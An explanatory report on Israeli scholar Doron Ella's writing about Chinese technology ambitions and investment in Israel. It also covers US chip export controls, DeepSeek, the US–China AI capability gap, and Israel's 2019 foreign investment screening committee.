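# Doron Ella on China's AI ambitions and US–China technology competition

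## Who is Doron Ella, and what has he written about China and technology?

Doron Ella is an Israeli political scientist who studies Chinese foreign policy. He lectures in international relations at the University of Haifa. From 2016 to 2022 he was a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute at Tel Aviv University. In his academic work, he asks how China behaves inside international organizations such as the World Bank. His policy papers are largely about what Chinese companies buy in Israel, why they buy it, and how closely the Israeli government should examine the deals.

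That second subject grew out of Chinese industrial policy. In 2015 the Chinese government issued Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into advanced manufacturing and technology, and encouraged Chinese companies to acquire know-how abroad. Israel was an attractive place to do so because it had a large start-up sector and no single body that reviewed foreign purchases. The United States, Israel's main ally, considered many such purchases a security risk, and after Donald Trump took office in 2017 his administration pressed Israel to reconsider its economic ties with China. Ella did most of his policy writing in those years. In it he discusses artificial intelligence (AI) only briefly, as one of several technologies that China wanted.

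### Career

Ella earned all three of his degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combining international relations with Asian studies for the first two. He studied advanced Chinese at Peking University in 2013–2014, and on his CV he rates his Chinese as good enough for professional work. This helps him study Chinese policy because he can read government plans without a translation.

Ella began his doctorate in 2015 and finished it in February 2020, under Yoram Haftel and Galia Press-Barnathan. He gives its title as "Categorization in International Organizations: China in the International Institutional Order", but the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's records end the title with "the International Liberal Order". Categorization here means sorting an organization's member states into groups, such as developed and developing, with different rights or duties.

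He joined INSS in 2016, a year into his doctorate, so he wrote nearly all of his policy papers as a doctoral student or very recent graduate. Over the same years he edited *Politika*, an Israeli political science journal, and taught at the Hebrew University, where he built a course on China in the international arena. He then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Toronto's Munk School (2020–2021) and the Hebrew University's Leonard Davis Institute (2021–2022). Haifa hired him in 2022. He began writing columns on China's foreign policy for the newspaper *Haaretz* in 2021 and was still doing so when he drew up his CV in about 2022.

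His research interests seem to have shifted a little since then. His CV listed investment screening, which is government review of foreign investments and acquisitions for national security risks. His University of Haifa faculty page now lists international political economy more broadly, and adds cybersecurity and standardization, the setting of common technical rules.

### INSS and its China program

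INSS dates from 2006 and incorporates the older Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. Its researchers write mainly for Israeli decision makers and the defense establishment, but also for journalists, academics and the general public. The institute describes itself as non-partisan.

The China program had a narrower purpose. Assaf Orion, then its director, wrote in the preface to Orion and Lavi's *Israel-China Relations* (2019) that the program was meant to support Israeli policymaking on China and give the relevant bodies practical recommendations. That collection includes Ella's longest policy chapter. Orion was a reserve brigadier general who had run the strategic division of the Israeli military's planning directorate. Matan Vilnai, a former ambassador to Beijing, had headed the program before him. The Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation funded the program, which is why INSS called Ella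 a "Glazer research associate" in 2018.

The program held meetings for officials and researchers and published their work together. Its 2019 collection opens with a piece by a Foreign Ministry official about the joint committee through which the Israeli and Chinese governments promote cooperation on innovation. A contribution from a representative of Israel's manufacturers follows, and then work by the program's own staff. Orion thought Israel was badly short of expertise. He wrote that without "a true revolution" in its practical knowledge of modern China, the country would find it hard to conduct useful policy over time. The program had plenty of work for a young researcher who read Chinese and was willing to compile lists of deals.

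INSS has since renamed the program the Glazer Israel-China Policy Center, and Ella no longer appears on its China staff page. The institute notes in its publications that the opinions are the authors' alone. This matters in Ella's case because several colleagues wrote about the same subjects at the same time and did not always reach the same conclusions.

### Policy papers

Ella's INSS papers run from 2016 to 2021 and cover much besides technology, including China's policy in the Middle East, its relations with Europe and Israeli–Chinese trade during the pandemic. In a 2019 paper, he and his colleague Ofir Winter examined why Egyptian officials had begun to praise the Chinese development model. The website me policy, which collects such work, summarizes that paper and another from 2019 on Egypt.

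Many of these papers start from official Chinese statements and end with advice to the Israeli government. One example is *China at the Dawn of a New Era?*, on the Communist Party congress of October 2017, the five-yearly meeting that sets policy and picks the leadership. Ella, Lavi and Orion (2017) went through Xi Jinping's speech and counted 14 of the 25 Politburo members as his apparent supporters. They also noticed that Politburo members had started to call Xi *lingxiu*, a leader in a spiritual sense, instead of the ordinary *lingdao*. Some Western researchers took Xi's rising status as a hint that he meant to stay beyond the usual two terms. The three authors thought it was too early to conclude this, given the checks and balances at the top of the Party.

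Four months later China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which Ella recorded in *Decisions from China's National People's Congress* (2018), his essay on that session. Many specialists also failed to predict the change, so it would be unfair to make much of Ella's mistake, but it does show a risk in his method. Official speeches are good evidence of the goals that Chinese leaders have declared but much poorer evidence of what they will do next, and this applies to technology plans as much as to term limits.

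Ella drew on a wider range of material for his 2019 chapter, *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*. He compared how the United States, Germany, Australia and Canada screen foreign investment, then compared Israel's arrangements with theirs. He used official documents from these countries, secondary literature, press reports and discussions with staff at various Israeli government bodies. None of the chapter's 67 notes cites a conversation with an official, so readers cannot tell which of its judgments about Israeli practice rest on those discussions. For individual deals, he relied heavily on newspapers, including Israeli ones. He used fewer Chinese government texts, but they include the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, which he cites in Chinese.

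The most original evidence in his policy work is a database he built for *Chinese Investments in Israel* (2021). It covers 463 investments, mergers and acquisitions by companies from China and Hong Kong between 2002 and December 2020. He took the deals from the commercial databases IVC and Crunchbase and from press releases in the Israeli and foreign media. For each deal he recorded the investor, the Israeli recipient, the year, the sector, the investor's type of owner and, if it had been reported, the price.

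Ella's database lists 463 deals, 449 of them in technology, but he found a price for only 131 of the technology deals. The known prices add up to about $9.1 billion, and nearly half of that comes from the $4.4 billion sale of the mobile gaming company Playtika in 2016. Prices were especially scarce for chips and semiconductors, where he found them for just 18 percent of deals. Ella assumes that the true total is significantly higher. Because so many prices are missing, the database is much more useful for counting deals than for measuring their value. He also warns that two years of decline after the 2018 peak are too few to establish a trend.

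Ella's treatment of ownership is also limited. He sorted the investors into state-owned enterprises (companies that a government owns wholly or partly), publicly traded companies, private companies and venture capital funds. He did not trace who held shares in the publicly traded companies, although he notes a claim that even a small government stake can bring influence. He also acknowledges that the Party can guide private firms. His categories therefore show a company's legal form but not how far Beijing directed a particular investment.

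Soon after the study appeared, Vidal (2021) reported its figures in detail in an Israeli financial press article, *Why are Chinese investors shying away from Israeli tech?* The article quotes Ella at length, but the quotations closely follow the study's conclusions, so they are not a separate statement of his views.

Ella also published two Hebrew articles in *Intelligence in Theory and Practice*, a journal for intelligence professionals. In 2019 he and Tal Henig-Hadar wrote about China's "three warfares" doctrine, which covers shaping public opinion, applying psychological pressure and using law as a weapon. In 2020 Ella wrote alone about intelligence and foreign investment, using China as the case study.

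### Academic articles and newspaper columns

Ella has published four peer-reviewed journal articles, which cover how states are sorted into categories, China's place in the UN climate convention, the design of development banks, and the bargain between China and the World Bank. He wrote the last one with Press-Barnathan, and it came out online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It is his most recent publication in the IUCC index of Israeli research.

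He writes these for other scholars, and he uses a broader range of methods in them than in the policy papers. On his CV he lists regression analysis, time series, structured comparison of similar cases, archival research, and discourse analysis, including of texts in Chinese. He also lists causal random forests, a machine-learning technique for estimating how the effect of one factor varies from case to case. He thus uses machine learning as a statistical tool in his academic work, but none of the four titles refers to technology.

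Much less information is available about Ella's *Haaretz* columns. He describes himself as a regular columnist on China's foreign policy, a subject broad enough to include technology. It is unclear what evidence he uses in the columns or whether he takes positions there that he did not take at INSS.

### How much of this concerns AI

Ella has written very little about China and technology. Ella's publication lists contain no paper devoted to AI, and none on AI governance, DeepSeek (the Chinese company whose model startled the industry in early 2025) or export controls, which restrict the sale of goods such as advanced chips to foreign buyers.

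His fullest discussion of AI is a single paragraph in the 29-page chapter from 2019. He lists it with robotics, cloud computing, big data and facial recognition as a field in which China had recently taken an interest, and reports American worries about where that might lead. He doesn't mention AI again in the chapter, and when he advises the Israeli government on sensitive acquisitions at the end, his examples are cyber technologies and semiconductors.

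Readers can't work out from Ella's deal data how much Chinese money went into Israeli AI, either. His 2021 database has a category for chips and semiconductors, with 39 deals, but no category for AI. In the list of deals at the back of his 2019 chapter, he filed only one entry under "AI and robotics." It was Singulariteam, an Israeli fund in which the Chinese companies Tencent and RenRen took part in a $102 million investment in 2015. By 2021 he was counting Singulariteam as a venture capital fund. Other companies on the 2019 list worked in areas that rely on machine learning, such as Cortica in visual search and ThetaRay in threat detection, but he classified them by what they sold.

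Timing explains much of the gap. Ella published his last INSS studies in 2021 and left the institute in 2022. That October, the United States imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other people wrote about DeepSeek for INSS in February 2025. In a Hebrew paper on the temptation of Chinese AI, Sobelman and Genkin (2025) warned Israel against technological shortcuts that would undermine its own infrastructure and digital sovereignty.

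In 2022 he was working on two papers closer to the subject. He and Mark Manger, his sponsor in Toronto, had presented one on why governments screen investment at the forefront of technology. He and Amit Sheniak were at an early stage of the other, on how China extends its data and cybersecurity policy abroad through legislation, and hoped to publish it in mid-2023. Neither title appears on Haifa's list of his publications, which runs to 2024, or in the IUCC index.

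Hebrew-language searches for Ella's name with "artificial intelligence" and with *Haaretz* found nothing by him. They did not cover interviews or pair his name with DeepSeek or chips, so he may well have written a column or made a broadcast remark on AI.

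## How does he explain China's drive to lead in AI and other technologies?

Ella explains China's drive to lead in AI much as he explains its drive in chips or robotics: the government sets a national goal, companies with ties to the state buy know-how abroad, and Chinese firms adapt it until they can compete with the sellers. He makes this argument in his essay on the 2018 National People's Congress, published in INSS's *Strategic Assessment* (2018), and in his 2019 chapter on foreign investment, though the essay doesn't mention AI. Later events fit his account fairly well for chips but less well for AI, because the best-documented Chinese advances in AI owe little to purchases of foreign companies.

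### From national plan to competitor

At the 2018 Congress, the government set a growth target of about 6.5 percent, below the previous year's growth of 6.9 percent. Ella took this as a sign that the leadership would accept slower growth while the economy moved from making and exporting consumer goods toward services and high technology. He noted that Made in China 2025 had gained importance at the Congress. He also expected Xi Jinping's open-ended tenure to lead China to plan further ahead and make ministries follow Xi's policy more exactly.

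A year later, in *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*, Ella added that the Chinese government openly counted buying foreign technology and adapting it to the Chinese market among the ways to reach its goal. He places Made in China 2025 in the twelfth five-year plan (2011–2015) but cites the thirteenth in his note, and the program was in any case a separate document.

Many of the Chinese firms rich enough to buy foreign ones belong wholly or partly to the state, which gives the Party a say in hiring, exports and the transfer of technology. Ella argues that the Party also influences private firms. He cites official figures for 2017 that put Party cells in more than 70 percent of private companies, most of which also had a Party member on the board. He first writes that private firms "sometimes" pursue the aims of the five-year plans abroad, but a paragraph later he concludes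 that all Chinese companies are subject to government influence and will probably act on the government's strategic interests as well as their own.

The 70 percent figure measures how common Party cells are, not whether they have any say over foreign acquisitions. Ella's list of Chinese deals in Israel from 2007 to 2017 also fits the argument poorly. More than a quarter of the entries belong to Horizons Ventures, a private Hong Kong fund that often took small stakes in products such as a digital calendar, a mobile keyboard and a travel app. Those investments are hard to attribute to a five-year plan. Ella also labels ownership inconsistently, calling the conglomerate Fosun "hybrid" when it buys an Israeli company in 2013 and "state owned" when it buys another in 2016.

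Ella says China's state-owned companies can borrow in layers from state banks to fund purchases, and can hope for rescue loans if a purchase goes badly. Their foreign competitors usually have no such backing. This is plausible, but the case Ella cites is the purchase of an Australian dairy, not a technology company.

Once a Chinese company has the technology, it develops it further in China. Ella's most detailed Israeli example is Toga Networks, a communications chip developer that Huawei secretly bought in 2010 and turned into its Israeli development center. Israeli firms complained that Toga was headhunting their senior engineers and that the resulting intellectual property ended up in China.

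Chinese leaders liked to describe the Chinese and Israeli economies as complementary, with Israel supplying ideas and China supplying factories. Ella thought this would not last, because China would become a competitor as well as a customer. In both texts he cites China's rise in a global innovation index, from 25th place in 2016 to 22nd in 2017. But Israel rose from 21st to 17th over the same year, so its lead grew slightly. He gives a better example in the 2018 essay, where he recalls that China used to export cheap, simple weapons. By 2017 it was the world's third-largest arms exporter, and its products included warplanes, drones and submarines.

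### Chips and AI

Ella writes more about chips than AI. His account of China's chip effort includes $150 billion in subsidies for the local industry (a *Financial Times* figure), purchases of specialist companies, the hiring of foreign engineers, mainly from Taiwan, and "massive industrial espionage."

Ella describes three deals that failed in 2016 under American scrutiny. Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-owned company, withdrew a $3.8 billion offer to the data storage company Western Digital after the parties had submitted the details to CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign acquisitions. Fairchild Semiconductor rejected a $2.6 billion offer from two state-owned Chinese corporations, which was higher than the American bids, because it didn't expect CFIUS to approve the sale. Only the third deal was formally blocked. President Obama stopped a Chinese investment fund from buying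 Aixtron, a German chip company with branches in the United States, on the grounds that its products had military uses, including in upgrades to the Patriot missile system.

Two details in this passage are wrong. Ella dates the Aixtron order to August 2016, but he cites a Reuters report from December 8 about the buyer dropping its bid after Obama's decision, which points to December. He also gives the Israeli company Alma Lasers as an example of a semiconductor specialist that China acquired, but Alma makes medical lasers, and his appendix lists it under "Medical Tech (semiconductors)." Neither mistake affects the argument about American policy, though the second leaves him without a good Israeli example of a Chinese chip acquisition at that point. Toga would have worked.

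Ella writes that China was investing heavily in local companies in AI and related fields and encouraging them to buy firms abroad. He reports American claims that China was adapting these technologies to track its citizens, forecast political protests and develop unmanned military vehicles and aircraft. He also cites the Chinese government's 2017 plan to become a leader in AI by 2030, and a warning from senior figures in the American tech industry that China could surpass the United States in advanced AI within five years.

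Ella repeats that warning without comment, but it is not his own forecast. His source dates from November 2017, so the five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. China had not overtaken anyone by then, and its developers spent the next two years catching up.

### From blocked purchases to export controls

In the deals Ella describes, the American government defended its technology mainly by refusing to let Chinese companies buy it. His chapter also contains an early case of a different approach, a trade ban that threatened to cut a Chinese company off from its suppliers. In April 2018 the United States imposed a ban of about seven years on trade with the telecom company ZTE over its suspected dealings with Iran and North Korea. Trump replaced the ban with a fine and a supervisory committee roughly three months later.

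The Biden administration took the same approach to advanced chips in 2022, when it began requiring licenses for certain exports to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The United States and its allies also restrict the machines and software that Chinese companies need to make such chips themselves.

Blocking a purchase keeps a Chinese company from acquiring one firm's staff, patents and production methods, but the company can usually still order that firm's products. The government can also block a purchase only when there is a deal to review. Export controls restrict the products themselves, whether or not the Chinese company ever tried to buy a firm. They also reach further geographically than reviews of Chinese investment in America. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* recounts how the United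 States used them to stop Huawei from having its chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

On the other hand, chips are much easier to move than companies. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Chinese companies could also rent processors abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The US Commerce Department has spent much of 2026 addressing such gaps. In May it confirmed that its license requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Another rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on November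 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Export controls are also easy to loosen. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a license requirement on the H20, then the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, and signaled that it would normally deny licenses. That December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

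### DeepSeek and the sources of China's progress

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of Ella's account because people investigated so closely how the company had built it. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and its low reported cost caused technology shares to fall sharply. Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin, not Ella, wrote the INSS paper on the model.

In *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, Sobelman and Genkin (2025) argue that DeepSeek's achievement was less dramatic than it seemed. The widely cited cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, of V3, a language model that DeepSeek released a month before R1. DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of R1. Industry estimates put the cost of V3 at about $500 million, including data centers, hardware, electricity and staff. Sobelman and Genkin also thought the gain in efficiency was roughly what one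 should expect, since better software and algorithms were already making AI training and use about three times as efficient every year. DeepSeek had shown great skill in applying its techniques, but Western companies had developed or used all of them before.

This history includes no foreign acquisition, and Sobelman and Genkin note that DeepSeek's staff were all graduates of Chinese universities. But "domestic research" doesn't quite describe it either, because the chips were American, bought before Washington tightened its rules in October 2023, and much of the underlying method was public. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds the same pattern among other developers. The Chinese companies Baichuan and 01.AI built models on the architecture of LLaMA, which the American company Meta had released openly. Ella discusses purchases, hiring and espionage, but not open research.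 For AI models, that omission matters more than any of his factual errors.

The state's role also looks smaller than he suggests. MERICS found that Beijing reserves its heaviest support for chips and leaves AI models mostly to companies, although it offers those companies a protected market and some local governments pay 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing costs. Ella's account of a national plan carried out with state money fits the chip industry much better. China's main national chip fund has had three phases since 2014, worth 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan. Together they total a little under $100 billion, less than the $150 billion Ella cites, but provinces and cities have added more.

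Even in chips, China gained little from buying foreign companies. Four of the seven failed deals in Ella's table of blocked acquisitions involved Tsinghua Unigroup, which later collapsed. The state fund mainly benefited domestic manufacturers, above all SMIC, which according to MERICS was still the only Chinese company able to make advanced 7-nanometer chips in 2025. But Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips at a lower price, and DeepSeek judged Huawei's best chip inadequate for training its models. By the target year of Made in China 2025, China could make AI chips but still depended on foreign ones.

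Robotics probably fits Ella's account best. Know-how in robotics is held in machines, patents and experienced engineers, so it makes sense to buy the whole company. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robot company Kuka, and in 2017 it paid $170 million for Servotronix, an Israeli maker of motion controls.

A more recent dispute comes closer to what Ella described. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and other Chinese labs of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training their own systems on millions of exchanges with Anthropic's models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports the accusation alongside the smuggling of Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the labs were adapting foreign technology at home much as Ella said they would, but they got it by using a product rather than buying a company.

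Sobelman and Genkin argued that export controls had been "too successful" because Chinese companies that couldn't get enough computing power learned to do more with less. American companies could then copy those methods and still have more chips, which would leave the two countries in a "strategic equilibrium." They cited o3-mini, an OpenAI model that beat R1 two weeks after R1's release, and attributed its advantage solely to better processors. But OpenAI also had different data, staff and years of earlier research, and one comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the chips. Their point about efficiency has held up better. In US government tests in 2026, DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks.

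Ella expected China to go from customer to competitor, but the paper also describes Israel becoming a possible customer of China, which he had not foreseen. When R1 came out, Israel's innovation ministry called it "a promising horizon" for a country that couldn't afford huge investments, and Sobelman and Genkin felt they had to warn Israelis against relying on Chinese chips and partnerships with Chinese AI firms.

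### How far behind is China now?

In the most careful public measurement, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. CAISI modeled the chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to give each model an overall score. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

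Other estimates make the gap look small. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3 percent. These numbers don't necessarily contradict CAISI's, because a comparison based mostly on tests every good model nearly aces will show a gap of a few percent even if the weaker model is most of a year behind on harder work. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, V4 Pro got 97 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78.

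Both sides have an interest in the answer. *China Daily* is a state newspaper, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and DeepSeek's own estimate is not far from CAISI's. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that openly released models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

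Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with American models again in July, and *Axios* responded by declaring the American lead erased, which was premature, at least for computer security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI's government tests, in which K3 did much worse than its American rivals at exploiting software flaws. However, CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

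Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear. It shrank for most of 2026 on the percentage measures, but in late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. CFR suggests the gap may also widen because American companies are using their own AI to develop the next models faster.

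## How did he think Israel should handle Chinese investment under American pressure?

Ella wanted Israel to keep accepting Chinese investment but to check sensitive deals for security risks before approving them. He argued this in his 2019 chapter, which INSS published two months before the government set up a committee to do some of this screening. The government left high tech out of the committee's work, although nearly all the Chinese deals in Ella's database were in technology. In 2019 and again in 2021, he suggested bringing at least some of the sector under review.

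### Four reasons for screening

Ella gives four reasons for watching Chinese investment in particular. Two of them, the Party's influence over companies and China's ambition to lead in technology, come from his account of Chinese industrial policy.

Ella also argues that the Chinese government uses its economic power for political ends. He mentions aid recipients that backed China in the South China Sea and countries that China pressed to cut ties with Taiwan. His most specific example is Greece, which vetoed a European Union statement criticizing China's human rights record after the Chinese state company COSCO took control of the port of Piraeus. The order of events fits his argument but doesn't prove it. Greece was also in a debt crisis and at odds with its European creditors, so it had other reasons to seek closer ties with China.

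The last reason is Israel's dependence on the United States, which Ella calls its "irreplaceable superpower patron." Israel had already quarreled seriously with Washington over its attempt to sell the Phalcon airborne radar to the Chinese military. The Defense Ministry later set up an agency to control military exports, and Ella cites this agency as a precedent for a body that would consider American reactions to the sale of Israeli companies.

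These reasons apply to different deals, and American officials worried about both. A foreign government gains political leverage mainly from ports, power stations and water plants, which a country can't easily do without. A stake in a software start-up gives it little leverage but may give it valuable know-how.

Ella also thought Israel was more exposed than larger Western countries. It had a greater need for Chinese money to fund public projects, and technology that leaked from China to Iran would threaten it directly.

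### How other countries screen

Ella compared four countries that each had a dedicated process for reviewing foreign purchases. The table is based on his descriptions. The Australian and Canadian thresholds are apparently in local dollars, though he doesn't name the currency.

| Country | Who decides | What triggers a review | State-owned buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The finance minister, advised by the Foreign Investment Review Board | A purchase of at least 20% of a company worth over $252 million, or of farmland for over $15 million; a higher limit for Chinese buyers outside sensitive sectors | Lower thresholds, stricter limits by sector, and a check on the foreign government's motives |
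| United States | The president, advised by CFIUS | A possible threat to national security, or foreign control of strategic assets | A longer and tougher investigation if a foreign government could gain control of essential assets |
| Canada | The industry minister on economic grounds, the cabinet on security grounds | A company value above $600 million for private buyers, or any deal that the government considers a security threat | Economic review from $354 million |
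| Germany | The economics ministry, subject to the government's approval | A buyer from outside the EU taking over 25% of a company, if officials see a risk to security or public order | No separate rule in Ella's account |

His account of the United States was out of date when it appeared. He describes an effort in Congress to widen CFIUS's powers, but Congress had passed a law doing so in August 2018, a year earlier. He also omits the Treasury from his list of CFIUS's members, although it chairs the committee. The omission matters because Israel later put its own Finance Ministry in charge, and readers of the chapter might think that arrangement is unique to Israel.

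Australia's experience shows the risk of refusing an investment late. In 2016 its government blocked Chinese buyers from acquiring a cattle business that covered about 1 percent of the country, and then a majority stake in the electricity network Ausgrid. In both cases the parties had already signed contracts, and the Chinese side complained of discrimination. Australia deliberately keeps its "national interest" test vague, and Canada does not define national security at all. Ella advised Israel instead to publish clear criteria that applied to every country. Clear rules are fairer to investors but easier to avoid, since a buyer who knows that review starts at a 20 percent stake can buy 19 percent.

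The comparison is better at explaining how governments screen investment than why some screen it more strictly than others. Ella addressed the second question in his working paper with Mark Manger.

Before 2019, Israel relied on each industry's regulator to review foreign investment. The insurance commissioner stopped Chinese groups from buying the insurers Clal and Phoenix, and regulators blocked the sale of the satellite company Spacecom on security grounds. But in 2015 the government gave a Chinese state company a 25-year concession to run a container terminal at Haifa, after a tender with no other bidder. Ella thought officials should discuss the strategic risks of such a deal beforehand, including what would happen in a war. He also found that no body was responsible for reviewing sales of civilian technology companies.

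### The 2019 advisory committee

On October 30, 2019, Israel's security cabinet approved an advisory committee on foreign investment. Three weeks later, in *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel* (2019), Ella called the committee "an important and necessary step" and attributed it to American pressure and Israeli fears of damaging relations with Washington.

The committee brought together senior officials from the Finance Ministry, the Defense Ministry and the National Security Council. Ella lists the Foreign Ministry as an observer, as does Axios' *Israel forms committee to monitor Chinese investments amid Trump pressure* (2019). The cabinet's text, in the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2019), inconsistently lists the ministry as both a member and an observer.

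A regulator considering a foreign investment could ask the committee for an opinion but didn't have to. Once asked, the committee had 30 days to reply. If it didn't reply, the regulator could assume it had no objection. The regulator made the final decision even if the committee's opinion was negative.

Ella compared Israel's committee with its counterparts abroad and found four differences. No foreign investment law supported Israel's committee. It advised regulators, whereas its counterparts advised senior politicians. Reporting was voluntary, although other countries often required it, especially from state-owned buyers. Finally, the government hadn't announced any special treatment for those buyers, and the resolution contains none.

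The published text of the resolution has two further weaknesses, which Ella doesn't discuss. The committee could give an opinion only if all its members agreed. If the Defense Ministry wanted to warn a regulator and the Finance Ministry disagreed, the regulator would hear nothing. A member could veto only the committee's advice, although Axios reported that each member would have a veto over deals with China. The resolution also gave regulators no new authority to consider national security, so a regulator who received a warning might have no legal right to act on it.

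### Why the government left out high tech

The committee covered finance, communications, infrastructure, transportation and energy, but Ella noticed at once that it left out high tech. He described the sector as a battlefield in the competition between the United States and China. He listed AI, cybersecurity, big data and robotics as civilian technologies that Israel could treat as dual-use because their military uses were growing.

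Israel's economic ministries had a serious argument for the omission. High tech drove much of the country's growth and depended on foreign capital, and the Finance Ministry feared that rigid controls would scare off investors and encourage skilled people to leave. Finance Minister Moshe Kahlon told his American counterpart, Steven Mnuchin, that regulation could drive start-ups out of Israel and badly damage its economy, according to Axios. Technology companies didn't want the government involved in their fundraising either. When officials drafted special controls on the sale of cyber companies in 2016, the industry protested, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu dropped the plan after a committee reviewed it.

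Later research supports part of their case. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, conclude that the effects of such restrictions extend well beyond the targeted foreign investors to domestic venture firms and start-ups. But China supplied less than 10 percent of the foreign capital in Israel, so losing some Chinese investors would not by itself leave the sector short of money. The harm would depend largely on whether the same rules also slowed down American investors. Ella's advice to treat all countries alike, given partly to avoid offending Beijing, makes that more likely.

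### What he recommended

In his chapter, Ella was willing to accept a committee of several ministries whose opinions weren't binding, rather than an Israeli CFIUS, provided that legislation required officials to weigh security alongside economics. He wanted the review to consider the size of the deal, who owned the buyer, how much of the industry foreigners already held, and what else the buyer controlled in Israel. He also suggested writing security conditions into public tenders so that unsuitable companies could not compete.

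After the cabinet's decision, he urged the government to work with the United States to define which sectors needed review, and to look for ways to manage the risk in high tech. He proposed a lower threshold and closer examination for companies under foreign government control. He also warned against letting political considerations influence the process or delaying investments the economy needed.

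Ella also thought the committee would need much better information about China. He wanted officials to study the five-year plans and the links between business and the Party, with American help. In his 2020 Hebrew article on intelligence and foreign investment, he argued that Israel needed "a real and immediate" effort to build a system that could supply the committee with relevant intelligence in real time. The advice is sensible, but better intelligence would help only with the deals that reached the committee.

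### An example: a Chinese state company buys into an AI start-up

Under the 2019 rules, a Chinese state-owned company could buy 30 percent of a private Israeli start-up that makes image-recognition software for factories without any review. The rules defined "foreign investment" as a deal that needed a regulator's approval, and the listed regulators oversaw banking, securities, insurance, transportation, communications, energy and water. An ordinary software start-up needs no license from any of them, so the committee would have no regulator to ask for a referral.

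If the start-up held a communications license and the buyer needed the Communications Ministry's approval, however, the ministry could consult the committee, but it could also decide not to, or ignore the reply. If the company made military technology, the Defense Ministry's export agency would have a say. Neither process would clearly cover civilian software that might someday have a military use.

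Under Ella's proposals, the committee would probably examine the purchase. In 2021 he suggested that it also cover some software companies, and state ownership would bring closer scrutiny. Officials would consider the buyer's ties to the Party, what China might do with the software, and how Washington would react.

However, Ella doesn't say how low the threshold should be, so a smaller stake might still escape review. He also doesn't say who would make the final decision. In his chapter, the committee gives its opinion to the regulator at the relevant ministry, but the start-up has no such regulator. The Economy Ministry would be a natural choice because it already supervises exports of civilian dual-use products, though Ella doesn't propose it. In the United States, CFIUS could review the purchase and the president could block it.

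### What his 2021 figures add

In *Chinese Investments in Israel*, Ella found that state-owned companies had supplied 53 percent of the known investment, about $10.2 billion, but had made only 5 percent of the deals, or about 23 in nearly two decades. Eight of those were in infrastructure, so his special threshold for state-owned buyers would have applied to at most about 15 technology deals out of 449. Private companies and venture capital funds made most of the others. If the Party can influence private firms as much as he says, screening for state ownership would miss most of the deals open to that influence.

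Screening by sector would cover far more deals. Ella counted 122 in life sciences, 108 in software and IT, and 39 in chips and semiconductors, and he recommended considering parts of all three sectors for review. Chinese investors still made 40 to 45 deals a year after the 2018 peak. Ella attributed the decline to China's limits on sending capital abroad, the pandemic and possibly American pressure.

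It is hard to tell whether American pressure or price decided the tender for the Sorek 2 desalination plant. In May 2020, days before the decision, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited Israel and warned against Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. A Hong Kong company then lost the tender. The Israeli press called this a surrender to Washington, but the Finance Ministry said the winner had offered a better price.

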